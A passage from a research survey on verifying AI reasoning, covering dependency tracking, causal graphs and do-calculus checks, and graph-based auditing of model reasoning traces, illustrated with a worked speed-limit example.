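The engine can also run the check in the other direction, to find what a withdrawal would affect. Write Dep(α) for the set of records that a record α directly rests on. If someone withdraws a record β, the records directly affected are:

Affected(β) = {α : β ∈ Dep(α)}

The engine then repeatedly adds any record that rests on one it has already found:

X₀ = Affected(β)

Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ ∪ {α : Dep(α) has a member in Xₖ}

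It stops when a round adds nothing new. The result is the full affected set, written Affected*(β).

In the Arden example, let β be the assumption about police recording. X₀ contains only "Injuries fell by 22%". X₁ adds the causal claim, and the next round adds nothing, so the speed limit never enters the set.

The query reports these records without changing their status. After the withdrawal, the causal claim is still labelled active, but the query follows the graph from that claim to the abandoned assumption and returns *ungrounded*.

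A second conversation from He and colleagues illustrates the query. In it, a team chooses software for editing documents together. The decision rests on three assumptions: documents are short, people edit them in bursts, and the company hasn't confirmed a plan for long-running documents. When the company confirms the plan, the affected set contains only the decision. An earlier conclusion, that building the software from scratch would take too long, doesn't need review because it rests on the deadline.

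### When a conclusion has a second ground

A limitation of this design is that extra evidence makes a claim more fragile. Each record has a single list of the records it rests on, and all of them must stand. If the hospital count enters the map through the Support operation, the engine adds it to the list for "Injuries fell by 22%", beside the report and the assumption about police recording. Withdrawing that assumption still makes the claim ungrounded, even though the hospital count would be enough on its own, and withdrawing the hospital count now does so too.

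The second ground survives only if the map contains two records for the same claim:

| How the program stores the two grounds | Result after withdrawing the police assumption |
|---|---|
| Doyle: two justifications for one statement | The claim stands on the hospital count. |
| De Kleer: two sets in one label | The claim holds under the hospital set. |
| He and colleagues: one record with one list | The claim is ungrounded. |
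| He and colleagues: two records for the same claim | The police version is ungrounded and the hospital version stands. |

Because there are two records of the fall in injuries, the causal claim further along the chain also needs two versions, one for each record, and the engine has to check the right one. If the engine matches the model's answer to the police version, it returns *ungrounded* without trying the other.

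He and colleagues prove that the affected set contains exactly the records with a chain of links to the withdrawn one. That is the right set to review, but some of the conclusions in it may still have enough support without the withdrawn record.

A mistaken objection is also hard to undo. None of the eight operations restores a weakened or abandoned record, so someone has to assert the claim again as a new record. Conclusions that rested on the old record stay linked to it and need new records too.

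### Results with retrieval and with the verifier

He and colleagues compared the verifier with retrieval from the same facts or conversation. They used three benchmarks:

- MemAB-FC gives the model up to 18,332 numbered facts, of which 35% to 40% are later replaced, and asks for current values. A single-hop question needs one fact, and a multi-hop question needs several linked facts.
- ReviseQA changes the premises of a logic problem seven times and asks after each change whether a conclusion still follows.
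- BEAM asks questions about long conversations on everyday subjects. Another language model scores the answers from 0 to 1.

The ranges below show the lowest and highest results among five models. The BEAM figures combine all five.

| Test | Condition | Retrieval | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemAB-FC | Single-hop | 0.46–0.95 | 0.94–0.98 |
| MemAB-FC | Multi-hop | 0.04–0.13 | 0.64–0.74 |
| ReviseQA | First two answers all correct | 0.36–0.51 | 0.51–0.63 |
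| ReviseQA | All seven answers correct | 0.12–0.28 | 0.16–0.35 |
| BEAM | Speakers had revised a premise | 0.202 | 0.249 |
| BEAM | Every premise still stood | 0.353 | 0.347 |

Dependency records explain little of the most striking result, the gain in multi-hop accuracy. In another condition, He and colleagues removed the replaced facts, then used the same keyword search as the retrieval baseline. This raised single-hop accuracy to between 0.93 and 0.98, almost as high as the full verifier's, but multi-hop accuracy reached only 0.12 to 0.31. The rest of the multi-hop gain came when the program followed links from one fact's object to the next fact's subject, as in an ordinary knowledge graph. He and colleagues didn't test a program that followed those links without first removing the replaced facts.

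Errors in the benchmark also limited the multi-hop scores. For 61 of the 400 questions, the program could reach the official answer only through a fact that the benchmark had replaced. One question depends on the capital of India, which a later fact changes to Grosseto, but the official answer is still New Delhi.

The BEAM results are closer to ordinary use. The verifier helped where the conversation had revised a premise, with a significant lead for three of the five models. Where every premise still stood, no model showed a significant difference. A program that tracks revisions should produce this pattern, but its own map determined which questions belonged to which group. The verifier also gave the models a list of replaced statements and their replacements, which alone might explain much of the gain.

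The five models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all old by the standards of late 2026. On ReviseQA, the smallest model's average score rose from 0.085 when it read the full text unaided to 0.396 with the verifier, and GPT-4o's rose from 0.345 to 0.508. Stronger models may therefore gain less on this kind of task.

A language model can also work out the affected set by reading. He et al. tested this on 64 cases from RECON, a benchmark of long investigation files. Each question asks which steps depend on a particular step, and the input included the correct links. When GPT-4o received only the relevant chain, about 550 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), it found exactly the right steps in all 64 cases. When it received the full outline of the investigation, about 51,000 tokens long, it was right in 61 cases and included one extra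 step in each of the other three.

The engine also scored 64 out of 64. But RECON's correct answers are the steps reached by following the links, so this mainly shows that the program works as designed. A version that checked only directly linked steps was right in 13 cases. The engine's advantages over GPT-4o are speed and cost. A query takes less than a millionth of a second, and each full-outline prompt to GPT-4o cost about $0.13.

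### What the proof covers

He and colleagues prove that the walk accepts an answer only if every record reachable from it in the map stands. The proof doesn't cover whether the map matches the conversation. If the Interpreter fails to link "Injuries fell by 22%" to the assumption about police recording, the claim still stands after the assumption is withdrawn, and the engine returns *grounded* without contradicting the proof.

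In the test of the Interpreter, four models labelled the operations in the debugging conversation. The scores below are from the prompt that gave the most help, which included definitions, examples and summaries of the map. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and an exact match means the model labelled everything in a turn correctly. Four of the 13 turns are key shifts, such as the one where an engineer abandons a hypothesis.

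| Interpreter | F1, all turns | Exact match, all turns | F1, key shifts | Exact match, key shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.91 | 63% | 0.83 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 52% | 0.74 | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 32% | 0.56 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.59 | 29% | 0.47 | 0% |

All four models did worse on the key shifts, where mistakes matter most. An Interpreter that misses a Revise operation keeps the abandoned claim and everything that rests on it. The models are also old now, and the test used only one short conversation. The scores measure only whether the Interpreter named the operations correctly, not whether it linked each claim to the right records.

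The Interpreter did much better on the benchmarks. On ReviseQA, GPT-4o recorded a removal in 4,355 of the 4,361 steps that withdrew a relevant premise. On the two shorter MemAB-FC streams, the Interpreter's map was almost identical to one built from the benchmark's own data. But those texts state each change explicitly, whereas people in conversation often only imply that they have changed their minds. For BEAM, GPT-4o extracted 53,222 statements and retired 18,696 of them. He and colleagues don't report comparing this map with one made by people.

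### Requiring assumptions in the record

One way to reduce missing links is to reject arguments that lack them. Certifying a safety-critical system often involves an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about the system to evidence. Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes having a language model draft such arguments for official decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a public benefit. The model writes a graph with separate nodes for claims, rules, evidence, assumptions, inferences and uncertainty. An ordinary program then accepts the graph only if it passes five checks:

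- Every claim has at least one piece of evidence, or a label that marks it as an assumption for a person to approve.
- All the evidence comes from authorised types of source.
- The argument includes every step that the rules require for that type of claim.
- No two claims directly contradict each other, unless the graph records the conflict.
- Every node written by a model has a record of the model, the prompt, the retrieved documents and any human edits.

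If a check fails, the program describes the problem, and the model or a person revises the draft. In Arden, the statement "Nothing else that affects injuries changed" would need either evidence or someone's approval as an assumption.

But this works only if the draft contains the statement. A draft that linked the causal claim directly to the city report would pass the first check, which counts links to evidence but doesn't assess whether the evidence is sufficient. Moghaddam provides worked examples but no measurements, and doesn't describe how to find which conclusions to reconsider when an approved assumption later fails.

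### Finding unstated assumptions

Neither Moghaddam nor He and colleagues test a method for finding assumptions that nobody has written down. The debugging conversation shows how easily people overlook them. An alert reports a problem with "the database", which the engineers take to mean the main database. In the fourth turn, one of them realises that the alert refers to Redis, a separate data store. The Expand awareness operation adds this possibility to the map only after she mentions it.

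For common types of claim, a checklist is probably the simplest remedy. Moghaddam's third check could require any before-and-after comparison to include a statement that the area, the definition of an injury and the method of recording stayed the same. This would have exposed the Arden assumption before anyone discovered the change in recording. A checklist can't cover an assumption its writers didn't foresee.

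Another method is to suppose that the evidence is accurate and the conclusion is false, and ask how both could be true. For the Arden claim, a model or a person might suggest that the police recorded fewer minor injuries, that traffic fell, or that the year before the change was unusually bad. The argument has to assume that each of these explanations is false. A language model could produce a long list of such assumptions, so a checker would keep only the doubtful ones that matter to the verdict.

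Failed predictions can also reveal assumptions. De Kleer's program for finding faults in circuits assumes that each component works, predicts measurements from those assumptions, and uses any contradiction to narrow down the faulty part. Suppose the Arden records imply that hospital admissions should have fallen, but admissions didn't fall. The checker can then test each listed assumption behind the prediction. If they are all true and the measurement is correct, the prediction must also depend on an assumption that isn't listed.

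A researcher could compare these methods using conclusions that people later withdrew because an assumption failed. The researcher would give each method only the original argument, then measure how often it listed the failed assumption and how many irrelevant ones it listed. The cases would have to be more recent than the model's training data, which might otherwise include an account of what went wrong.

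## Using causal graphs to check causal claims

In Arden's dependency records, the causal claim depends on the assumption that nothing else affecting injuries changed. That assumption is too broad to check directly. A causal graph, whose arrows show which variables may directly affect which others, divides it into smaller assumptions. Given a graph, a checker can work out which comparison of the figures would measure the effect.

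### Why the fall in injuries is not enough

Injuries fell from 18 a month to 14, a drop of 22%, but "Lowering the limit cut injuries by 22%" also means that injuries would have stayed at 18 a month if the city had left the limit alone. No record can confirm this directly, because nobody observed that year with the old limit.

Suppose the city also recorded whether the roads were busy or quiet each month:

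| | Busy months | Quiet months | Injuries per busy month | Injuries per quiet month | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year before | 9 | 3 | 20 | 12 | (9 × 20 + 3 × 12) / 12 = 18 |
| Year after | 3 | 9 | 20 | 12 | (3 × 20 + 9 × 12) / 12 = 14 |

After the limit was lowered, the average number of injuries per month stayed the same among busy months and among quiet months. The overall average fell only because there were fewer busy months. Whether the lower limit reduced injuries therefore depends on whether it reduced traffic.

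Perhaps a bypass opened in March 2024 and drew traffic out of the centre, and the city lowered the limit because the centre was no longer a through route. Or perhaps drivers began to avoid the centre because of the lower limit. Each explanation has its own graph:

| Graph | Arrows |
|---|---|
| Bypass graph | bypass → limit, bypass → traffic, traffic → injuries, limit → injuries |
| Detour graph | limit → traffic, traffic → injuries, limit → injuries |

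Both include an arrow from the limit to injuries, because slower cars might cause fewer injuries at any level of traffic.

A confounder is a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. In the first graph, the bypass is a confounder because it affects the limit directly and injuries through traffic. A mediator is a variable through which the cause affects the outcome, such as traffic in the detour graph.

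The missing arrows are the strongest assumptions in a graph. An arrow from the limit to traffic would allow an effect of any size, including zero. Leaving it out, as in the bypass graph, means assuming that changing the limit alone would not affect traffic at all. The detour graph has no arrow into the limit, which means assuming that nothing affecting injuries also influenced the city's decision to change the limit. A reviewer should therefore spend more time on the missing arrows than on the ones drawn. If the checker stores each missing arrow as an assumption in the dependency records, it can withdraw the causal claim when one of those assumptions turns out to be false.

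### Intervention and adjustment

An intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(x), sets a variable to a value from outside. In the graph, it removes every arrow into that variable. P(injuries | limit = 30) describes injuries in months when the limit happened to be 30 km/h. P(injuries | do(limit = 30)) describes what injuries would be if someone imposed that limit regardless of the usual reasons for setting it. The two probabilities can differ in the bypass graph because observing a limit of 30 is a sign that the bypass is open, but imposing the limit doesn't open it.

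Let Y be injuries in a month, x the limit and z the level of traffic. Average injuries under an imposed limit are

E[Y | do(x)] = Σ E[Y | do(x), z] × P(z | do(x))

where the sum runs over busy and quiet months. The formula takes average injuries at each level of traffic and weights them by how common that level would be under the imposed limit. In both graphs, the first factor equals the average in the records, which is 20 for busy months and 12 for quiet ones. The graphs disagree about the weights.

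In the bypass graph the limit has no effect on traffic, so the weights are simply the shares of busy and quiet months in the whole period. This gives the adjustment formula:

E[Y | do(x)] = Σ E[Y | x, z] × P(z)

Twelve of the 24 months were busy, so the result is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 12 = 16 injuries a month under either limit. The lower limit had no effect, and the verdict is *contradicted*.

In the detour graph, the limit affects traffic, so the weights are the shares seen under each limit. The weighted averages are 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 12 = 18 for the old limit and 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 12 = 14 for the new one. The total effect is the full fall of 4 injuries a month, and the verdict is *supported*. Adjusting for traffic here would be a mistake because it would hold fixed the variable through which the limit worked. The resulting estimate of zero would measure only the limit's effect apart from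 traffic. The university study that compared months of equal traffic therefore counts against the claim only if the bypass graph is right.

Pearl's back-door criterion is a general rule for choosing which variables to adjust for. They must block every path between the cause and the effect that has an arrow pointing into the cause, and they must not include anything the cause affects. Traffic meets both conditions in the bypass graph and fails the second in the detour graph.

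Both explanations could be partly true. Suppose the bypass alone would have reduced the number of busy months from 9 to 6, and the lower limit removed another 3. With the old limit, the second year would have averaged 16 injuries a month, so the limit cut the average from 16 to 14, or by 12.5%. Neither calculation above gives that answer. The right method would be to adjust for the bypass instead of traffic. That requires an average for months with the bypass and the old limit, but there are none, because the lower limit was in force in every month with the bypass and in no others.

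If there is no reason to prefer one graph, the verdict is *not settled*. A checker can still report that the claim holds if the lower limit drove the traffic away and fails if the traffic would have left anyway.

### What the data can test

A graph has consequences that data can contradict. The main ones are conditional independences. Two variables are independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one gives no further information about the other. To find the independences that a graph implies, a program traces every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks whether something blocks it:

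- In a chain (limit → traffic → injuries), holding the middle variable fixed blocks the path.
- In a fork (limit ← bypass → traffic), holding the middle variable fixed also blocks it.
- In a collider, both arrows point into the middle variable. The path starts out blocked, and holding the middle variable fixed opens it.

If every path between two variables is blocked, the graph implies that they are independent. This test is called d-separation. Selecting cases based on a collider, a variable that two others on the path both cause, can create an association between those causes. For example, if a council reviews only streets with heavy traffic or many injuries, every quiet street on its list has many injuries, so heavy traffic appears to prevent injuries among the listed streets.

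If we remove the arrow from the limit to injuries in both Arden graphs, each graph implies that injuries are independent of the limit given traffic. The monthly averages fit this, with 20 injuries in busy months and 12 in quiet ones, whether or not the limit was in force. This is some evidence against a direct effect, but it doesn't favour either graph. If nobody recorded the bypass, the two graphs imply exactly the same independences, so more months of the same data could never distinguish them.

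With a record of the bypass, the bypass graph would also predict that traffic doesn't depend on the limit while the bypass is open. The first two years can't test this because the bypass and the lower limit arrived together, but the city raised the limit to 40 km/h on 1 September 2025. Continued low traffic after that would favour the bypass graph, while a return of the busy months would favour the detour graph. But by December there would be only three full months of figures, all from one autumn, and 40 km/h is still below the original limit.

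An unmeasured cause can hide a direct effect from the independence test. Suppose the lower limit prevented two injuries a month at every level of traffic, while an unrecorded rise in cycling added two. The table would look the same, and the test would pass even though the limit had a direct effect. A graph can therefore be wrong even when it agrees with the data, although data can rule out some wrong graphs.

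### Searching for a derivation

Once someone has chosen a graph, a program can check the algebra. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes DoVerifier, which determines whether one causal expression follows from another under a given graph. Correct answers can be written in different ways. P(Y | do(X), Z) and P(Y | X, Z) are equal in some graphs but not others, and comparing the text can't show which. The wrong answer P(Y) scored 0.91 out of 1 on BERTScore, a common measure of text similarity, when the reference was P(Y | X).

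DoVerifier uses ordinary probability rules and the three rules of do-calculus, which Pearl published in 1995. In the rules below, y is the outcome, and x, z and w are other variables or groups of variables:

- Rule 1 adds or drops an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w). It applies if y and z are independent given x and w in the graph without the arrows into x.
- Rule 2 exchanges an action for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w). It applies if the same independence holds without the arrows into x and the arrows out of z.
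- Rule 3 adds or drops an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w). It applies if the independence holds without the arrows into x and the arrows into z. If z contains several variables, the arrows into any that lead to w stay in place.

The Arden calculation used two of these rules. Rule 2 allows the recorded average at each level of traffic to stand in for the average under an imposed limit. Rule 3 allows P(z) to replace P(z | do(x)), but it doesn't apply in the detour graph because the limit affects traffic there.

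The program searches as follows:

1. It starts with one expression and applies every rule whose condition holds in the graph.
2. It keeps each new expression that it hasn't seen before, then applies the rules to those.
3. If it reaches the target, it returns the sequence of rules as a proof.
4. If it reaches a set number of steps first, it returns nothing.

Someone could check the simple before-and-after comparison in Arden by asking whether P(injuries | do(limit)) equals P(injuries | limit). DoVerifier would find a one-step proof in the detour graph and no proof in the bypass graph. It couldn't check the adjusted figure of 16, because each of its rules turns one probability into another and the adjustment formula is a sum of products.

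He and colleagues prove that any derivation the program returns is valid for the graph it received, and that a search without a step limit finds every derivation made of these single steps. With a limit, a search may fail simply because the proof needs more steps than the limit allows.

The program made no errors on more than 10,000 synthetic pairs of expressions. Each pair came from applying one to four valid rules to a starting expression, so a derivation always existed. The test shows that the search finds proofs, but it doesn't measure how often the program accepts false pairs, because it included none.

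The second test used CLadder, a benchmark of causal questions with known graphs and formal answers. Four small models each wrote a graph and an expression. The table shows the percentage of answers each checker accepted. The last column shows DoVerifier's percentage after the program pointed out problems and the model tried once more.

| Model | Exact match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier | DoVerifier, second attempt |
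|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 60 | 73 | 93 |
| Mistral-7B | 58 | 80 | 94 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88 | 66 | 90 | 98 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 80 | 58 | 84 | 87 |

GPT-4o was an unreliable judge. It must have rejected at least 22% of all Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers even though they matched the reference exactly. DoVerifier's higher figures are less informative than they look because He and colleagues define a correct answer as one that can be derived under the graph. Most of the additional matches involved exchanging an action for an observation, as in Rule 2.

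The feedback was based only on the model's graph and expression, not on the right answer. One message warns against holding a mediator fixed, as adjusting for traffic would do in the detour graph. He and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from asking the model again. They also found that feedback helped less when the model had drawn the wrong graph, since the rules of do-calculus can't correct a wrong arrow. The questions involve few variables, and some newer models already answer nearly all of them correctly.

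### Asking language models for the graph

DoVerifier's guarantee does not specify who draws the causal graph. Researchers usually ask experts to draw it, which takes time. *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich, 2025) tries language models instead, using 400 records about sleep, health and work. The study used GPT-4o and a Claude model. One interpreted links suggested by a statistical method and proposed 12 causal relationships, and the other reviewed them and confirmed 10.

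The language models' background knowledge helped them choose the direction of the arrows. A graph built by a purely statistical method had arrows from occupation to age and gender, which is backwards. The language models' graph had gender affecting occupation. The second model also named possible confounders that weren't in the data, including depression, income and the freedom to adjust one's working hours. Such suggestions help with a claim like Arden's, where the missing variable could be a bypass that nobody thought to record.

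The evidence that the graph was correct is weak. Shaposhnyk and colleagues had no known true graph to compare it with. They checked the links with regressions, and 11 of the 12 were statistically significant, but such a test can't establish the direction of a link. An arrow from stress to heart rate passed in the statistical graph, and the reverse arrow passed in the language models' graph.

They also compared the graphs by entropy, which measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are. The language models' graph had a slightly lower average entropy (1.42) than the statistical and human graphs (both about 1.48). Lower entropy means more definite predictions, but not necessarily correct ones. The human graph was also a modest standard for comparison, because the people who drew it had limited knowledge of the subject.

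### Building and probing causal paths

Lan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-Audit*, describe a system that has a language model build a graph and then question its own arrows. The system answers whether a change would make an outcome more or less likely, without any documents to consult:

1. The model extracts the cause and the outcome from the question.
2. It proposes up to three direct effects of the cause and labels each one as an increase or a decrease. The system keeps the two most relevant effects, asks for their effects, and continues for up to four steps.
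3. The system collects paths from the cause to the outcome. It discards any that contradict the question, then asks the model whether changing the first variable in each link would really change the second.
4. It multiplies the scores for the links in a path and removes the path if the result is below 0.6.
5. It adds up the weights of the remaining paths for "more" and for "less". If one side clearly wins, it gives that answer. Otherwise the model reads the paths and decides.

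For Arden, the model might generate one link in which a lower limit decreases traffic and another in which more traffic increases injuries. Multiplying the negative sign of the first link by the positive sign of the second gives a negative sign, so the path implies that a lower limit reduces injuries. If the links scored 0.9 and 0.8, the path would score 0.72 and be kept.

This procedure cannot find a confounder like the bypass, because it starts from the cause and follows its effects, and never looks for what affected the cause. It would probably output "less" whether traffic fell because of the limit or because of a bypass, and it gives no figure to compare with 22%.

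Lan and colleagues tested the system with three small models on three sets of questions. The table compares its accuracy with the best result from four alternatives: a direct answer and three methods that prompt the model to reason in text.

| Questions | Model | Best alternative | Causal-Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical (200) | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.0% | 67.0% |
| | Mistral-7B | 46.0% | 74.5% |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 60.5% | 81.5% |
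| Science (212) | Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1% | 67.9% |
| | Mistral-7B | 41.5% | 65.1% |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 56.1% | 60.4% |
| General (100) | Llama-3.1-8B | 77.0% | 79.0% |
| | Mistral-7B | 81.0% | 87.0% |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 71.0% | 79.0% |

Causal-Audit came first in every row, but the figures are the best of several attempts, and guessing would score about 50%. The 67.9% for Llama on the science questions is also the highest score from 12 combinations of settings tried on those questions. The lowest score, 62.3%, was still above the best alternative.

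The labels are a bigger problem for the claim that the system reasons about causes. The medical questions ask how changing a symptom or other patient detail would affect the probability of a disease, but Lan and colleagues based the labels on how often the two occurred together in patient records. Diseases generally cause symptoms, so suppressing a cough doesn't cure the pneumonia causing it, yet a system could answer every question correctly according to the labels by reporting the correlation. For the general questions, they derived the labels by multiplying the signs along a path of causal statements taken from the web, and Causal-Audit uses the same rule to answer. All three question sets exclude cases where the answer is "no effect", which would be the correct answer for Arden if the bypass graph is right.

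A worked example shows that auditing each link may catch few errors. The question was how the absence of new fatigue, aches or discomfort would affect the probability of Chagas disease, and the expected answer was "less". Causal-Audit reached that answer through three paths. In one, the absence of symptoms worsens overall health, and better health makes Chagas disease more likely. In another, a higher probability of infection makes Chagas disease less likely. The audit scored the links it retained at about 0.9 to 1.0. The final answer was correct because these mistakes produced the right sign.

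The system prints its paths, so a reader can see these mistakes, which is an advantage over a bare answer. But Lan and colleagues state that the system does no formal identification, so it never derives whether the data and graph together determine the effect. DoVerifier guarantees that each step is valid given the graph, but the graph may be wrong. Causal-Audit offers no such guarantee because the same model proposes and approves the links.

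### Which causal errors models make

*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) uses a separate model to audit another model's reasoning. Without being given the right answer, the auditor checks whether the steps support the conclusion and prompts the other model to revise. The causal part of the test uses short stories with a built-in trap, such as a confounder or a collider. The five models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, most of them old by late 2026.

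In 51 cases, none of the five recovered after the auditor's hints:

| Type of failure | Cases out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Confounding | 17 |
| Using evidence of association for a claim about an intervention | 16 |
| Answering "valid" with little or no reasoning | 8 |
| Other, such as assuming that a later event was an effect | 5 |
| Collider or selection bias | 3 |
| Measurement error | 2 |

Chang and Geng call the second type "rung collapse", after Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactuals. A model would make this error if it used only the averages of 18 and 14 to conclude that the lower limit cut injuries. In some of the 16 cases, the story offered better evidence from a randomised trial, but the models weakened a sound argument by also citing historical trends.

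These counts describe only the hardest cases, so they don't show how often models confuse association with causation in general. The standard was also strict. In at least two of the confounding cases, the models reached the correct verdict but failed to name the confounder.

Even the share of hard cases is uncertain. Chang and Geng say the causal test had 1,000 cases per model, which would make the 51 hard cases about 5% of it. But every accuracy and change in accuracy in their comparison of audit styles corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 226, which they give elsewhere as the size of a subsample. If the 51 came from those 226, they would be about 23%.

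The auditor often noticed that something was wrong but gave it the wrong name. On a sample of 2,712, Chang and Geng measured recall, the share of each trap that the auditor caught, and precision, the share of its diagnoses that were correct:

| Trap | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding | 92.4% | 86.1% |
| Selection bias | 89.8% | 33.3% |
| Goodhart's law (people game the measure) | 87.6% | 22.0% |
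| Collider | 83.6% | 45.2% |
| Feedback loop | 81.2% | 14.5% |

Mistaking a collider for a confounder is particularly harmful because a model told to adjust for confounders will hold the collider fixed, which creates a false association instead of removing one.

The strictest version of the audit named the suspected trap and made the model write out a causal graph before answering. Accuracy rose by 9.7 points for Llama 3.3, 8.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.9 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini, but fell by 2.2 for GPT-4o. Chang and Geng introduced the two changes together, so their results don't show whether the graph caused the gains. About half of the errors the auditor detected remained after revision. In one of them, GPT-4o wrote that it had relied on evidence of association, then treated a mediator as a confounder. In Arden's detour graph, the same mistake would make a fall of 4 injuries a month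 look like no effect.

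## Graphs of a model's reasoning and recorded actions

Chang and Geng's auditor reads a model's reasoning as text. Long reasoning traces are hard to read this way because a model may try an approach, abandon it, correct a figure and repeat itself before it answers. A graph can show which steps in the text lead to the answer, so a reviewer can work backwards from the answer. Programs can also draw graphs of an AI agent's recorded actions, such as the files it opened and the tests it ran.

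### Turning a reasoning trace into a graph

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, convert a trace into a graph in three steps:

1. They split the text into short pieces. Most pieces are whole sentences, but "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" becomes two, because one half calculates and the other plans.
2. They label each piece as planning, reasoning, reflection, fact, restatement, assumption, example or conclusion. The user's question and any supplied documents have a separate label, context.
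3. They link each piece to the earlier ones it uses or responds to. There are 14 types of link, and every link runs from an earlier piece to a later one.

Suppose a model works out the Arden injury figure like this:

| Step | Text | Label | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The report gives 18 injuries a month before the change and 14 after it. | Restatement | Restates the report |
| 2 | I need the percentage fall. | Planning | Proceeds from step 1 |
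| 3 | (18 − 14) / 18 is 20%. | Reasoning | Carries out step 2, using step 1 |
| 4 | Let me check that. | Planning | Begins a check of step 3 |
| 5 | 4 / 18 is 22%. | Reasoning | Carries out step 4, using step 1, and corrects step 3 |
| 6 | So lowering the limit cut injuries by 22%. | Conclusion | Inferred from step 5 |

Step 3 is wrong, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The link from step 5 to step 6 is a bigger concern. It shows only that the text presents the conclusion as an inference, not that the inference is sound. The fall in injuries may have had another cause.

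To test whether people apply the labels consistently, four of the researchers annotated 31 traces, with two people working separately on each. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.89 for the labels and 0.92 for the links, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. But one person had already split the text into steps for everyone, so these figures don't measure disagreement about where a step begins and ends. People outside the project might also agree less.

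Language models then annotated 1,260 traces from five models, covering competition mathematics, science questions and debating topics. The best automatic annotators had an F1 score of 0.87 for labels but only 0.65 for links when compared with the human annotations. When the researchers corrected 30 automatic graphs by hand, the original links scored 0.87 against the corrected versions. This higher score for links may be too high, because people editing a finished graph can easily leave a doubtful link in place.

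### What happens to wrong steps

According to the graphs, most of the wrong steps that Lee and colleagues found in reasoning models' traces had no effect on the final answer. Of all the wrong steps, 79.6% had no path to the answer, 6.0% fed into a correct answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. A checker that rejected every trace containing an error would therefore discard many correct answers.

These percentages rely on the automatic links. A language model also judged whether each step was correct, given only the earlier steps linked to that step. A missing link could therefore hide a path to the answer and leave the model without information it needed to judge a step.

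The models often corrected themselves. On average, a trace contained 19 checks of recent steps and 6 of a whole solution. Where a model explicitly corrected a step, the share of correct steps rose from 64% before the correction to 84% after.

The model's comments, such as "Looks good" or "I am not sure", also indicated whether a step was likely to be correct. In mathematics and science, 78% of the steps with a positive comment were correct, compared with 66% of those with an uncertain comment and 46% of those with a negative one. A reviewer with little time could start with the steps the model doubted, but more than a fifth of the steps it approved were also wrong.

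### Dividing a trace among auditors

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph to divide up the work of checking a trace. A language model sorts the text into five levels. For Arden, the goal might be to measure the change in injuries, the strategy to compare two years, the tactic to calculate a percentage, the step to subtract 14 from 18, and the operation to divide 4 by 18. Links record relations such as "depends on", "validates" and "contradicts".

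TRUST sends each piece to auditors, which can be ordinary programs, language models or people, depending on the piece's type and difficulty. The auditors vote without seeing each other's votes, and a weighted total of the results determines whether the whole trace passes. A blockchain, a shared record designed to resist later changes, stores the votes. TRUST pays auditors for correct votes and can fine them for wrong ones. Each auditor sees only some of the pieces, which protects the model owner's proprietary reasoning but makes contradictions between distant pieces harder to notice.

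Voting helps if the auditors make independent mistakes. With k honest auditors who are each wrong with probability ε, the chance of at least q correct votes is

P = Σ C(k, c) × (1 − ε)ᶜ × εᵏ⁻ᶜ

where c runs from q to k, and C(k, c) is the number of ways to choose c auditors from k. If five people are each wrong 30% of the time, at least three of them will be right about 84% of the time.

Huang and colleagues extend this formula to dishonest auditors and whole traces. They assume error rates of 30% for people, 5% for language models and zero for programs, and calculate that accuracy can exceed 99.99%. In their test on 200 annotated traces, accuracy was 72.4%. The language models they tested individually were wrong at least 32% of the time, compared with the assumed 5%. Models with similar training may also make the same mistakes.

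A simple majority vote among language models scored 68.7% in the same test. When the researchers reversed 20% of the votes to simulate corrupt auditors, TRUST scored 63.4% and the majority vote 61.4%. By these figures, TRUST's lead shrank from 3.7 points to 2.0 under corruption, although the researchers describe it as widening.

In another test, TRUST scored 34.1%, while GPT-OSS-20B working alone scored 60.9%. But the single model was heavily biased. Its approval rate was 44 points higher for its own traces than for another model's.

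TRUST did better in a small trial with 15 PhD students and 10 school-level mathematics problems. Its F1 score was 0.89, compared with 0.77 for people working without it and at most 0.50 for a single language model. When the researchers cut the traces at random or into fixed lengths instead of using the graph, the score fell to 0.40. This suggests that how the traces are divided affects the score, but ten problems are too few to show by how much.

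### Finding the first wrong step

*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, 2026) tests whether models can build correct graphs. Each node contains a sub-question, its answer and the passages that support it. An edge runs from one node to another when the first answer is needed to work out the second. For the fall in Arden's injuries, the sub-questions "What was the average before?" and "What was the average after?" would both link to "What was the percentage fall?"

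They compared the models' graphs with the ones supplied by MuSiQue, a set of 2,417 questions that each require several facts. They gave the models different amounts of help. The table shows five of the nine models, with all scores running from 0 to 1:

| Model | Links, given the sub-questions and answers | Sub-answers, given the sub-questions | Links recovered, given only the question and passages |
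|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
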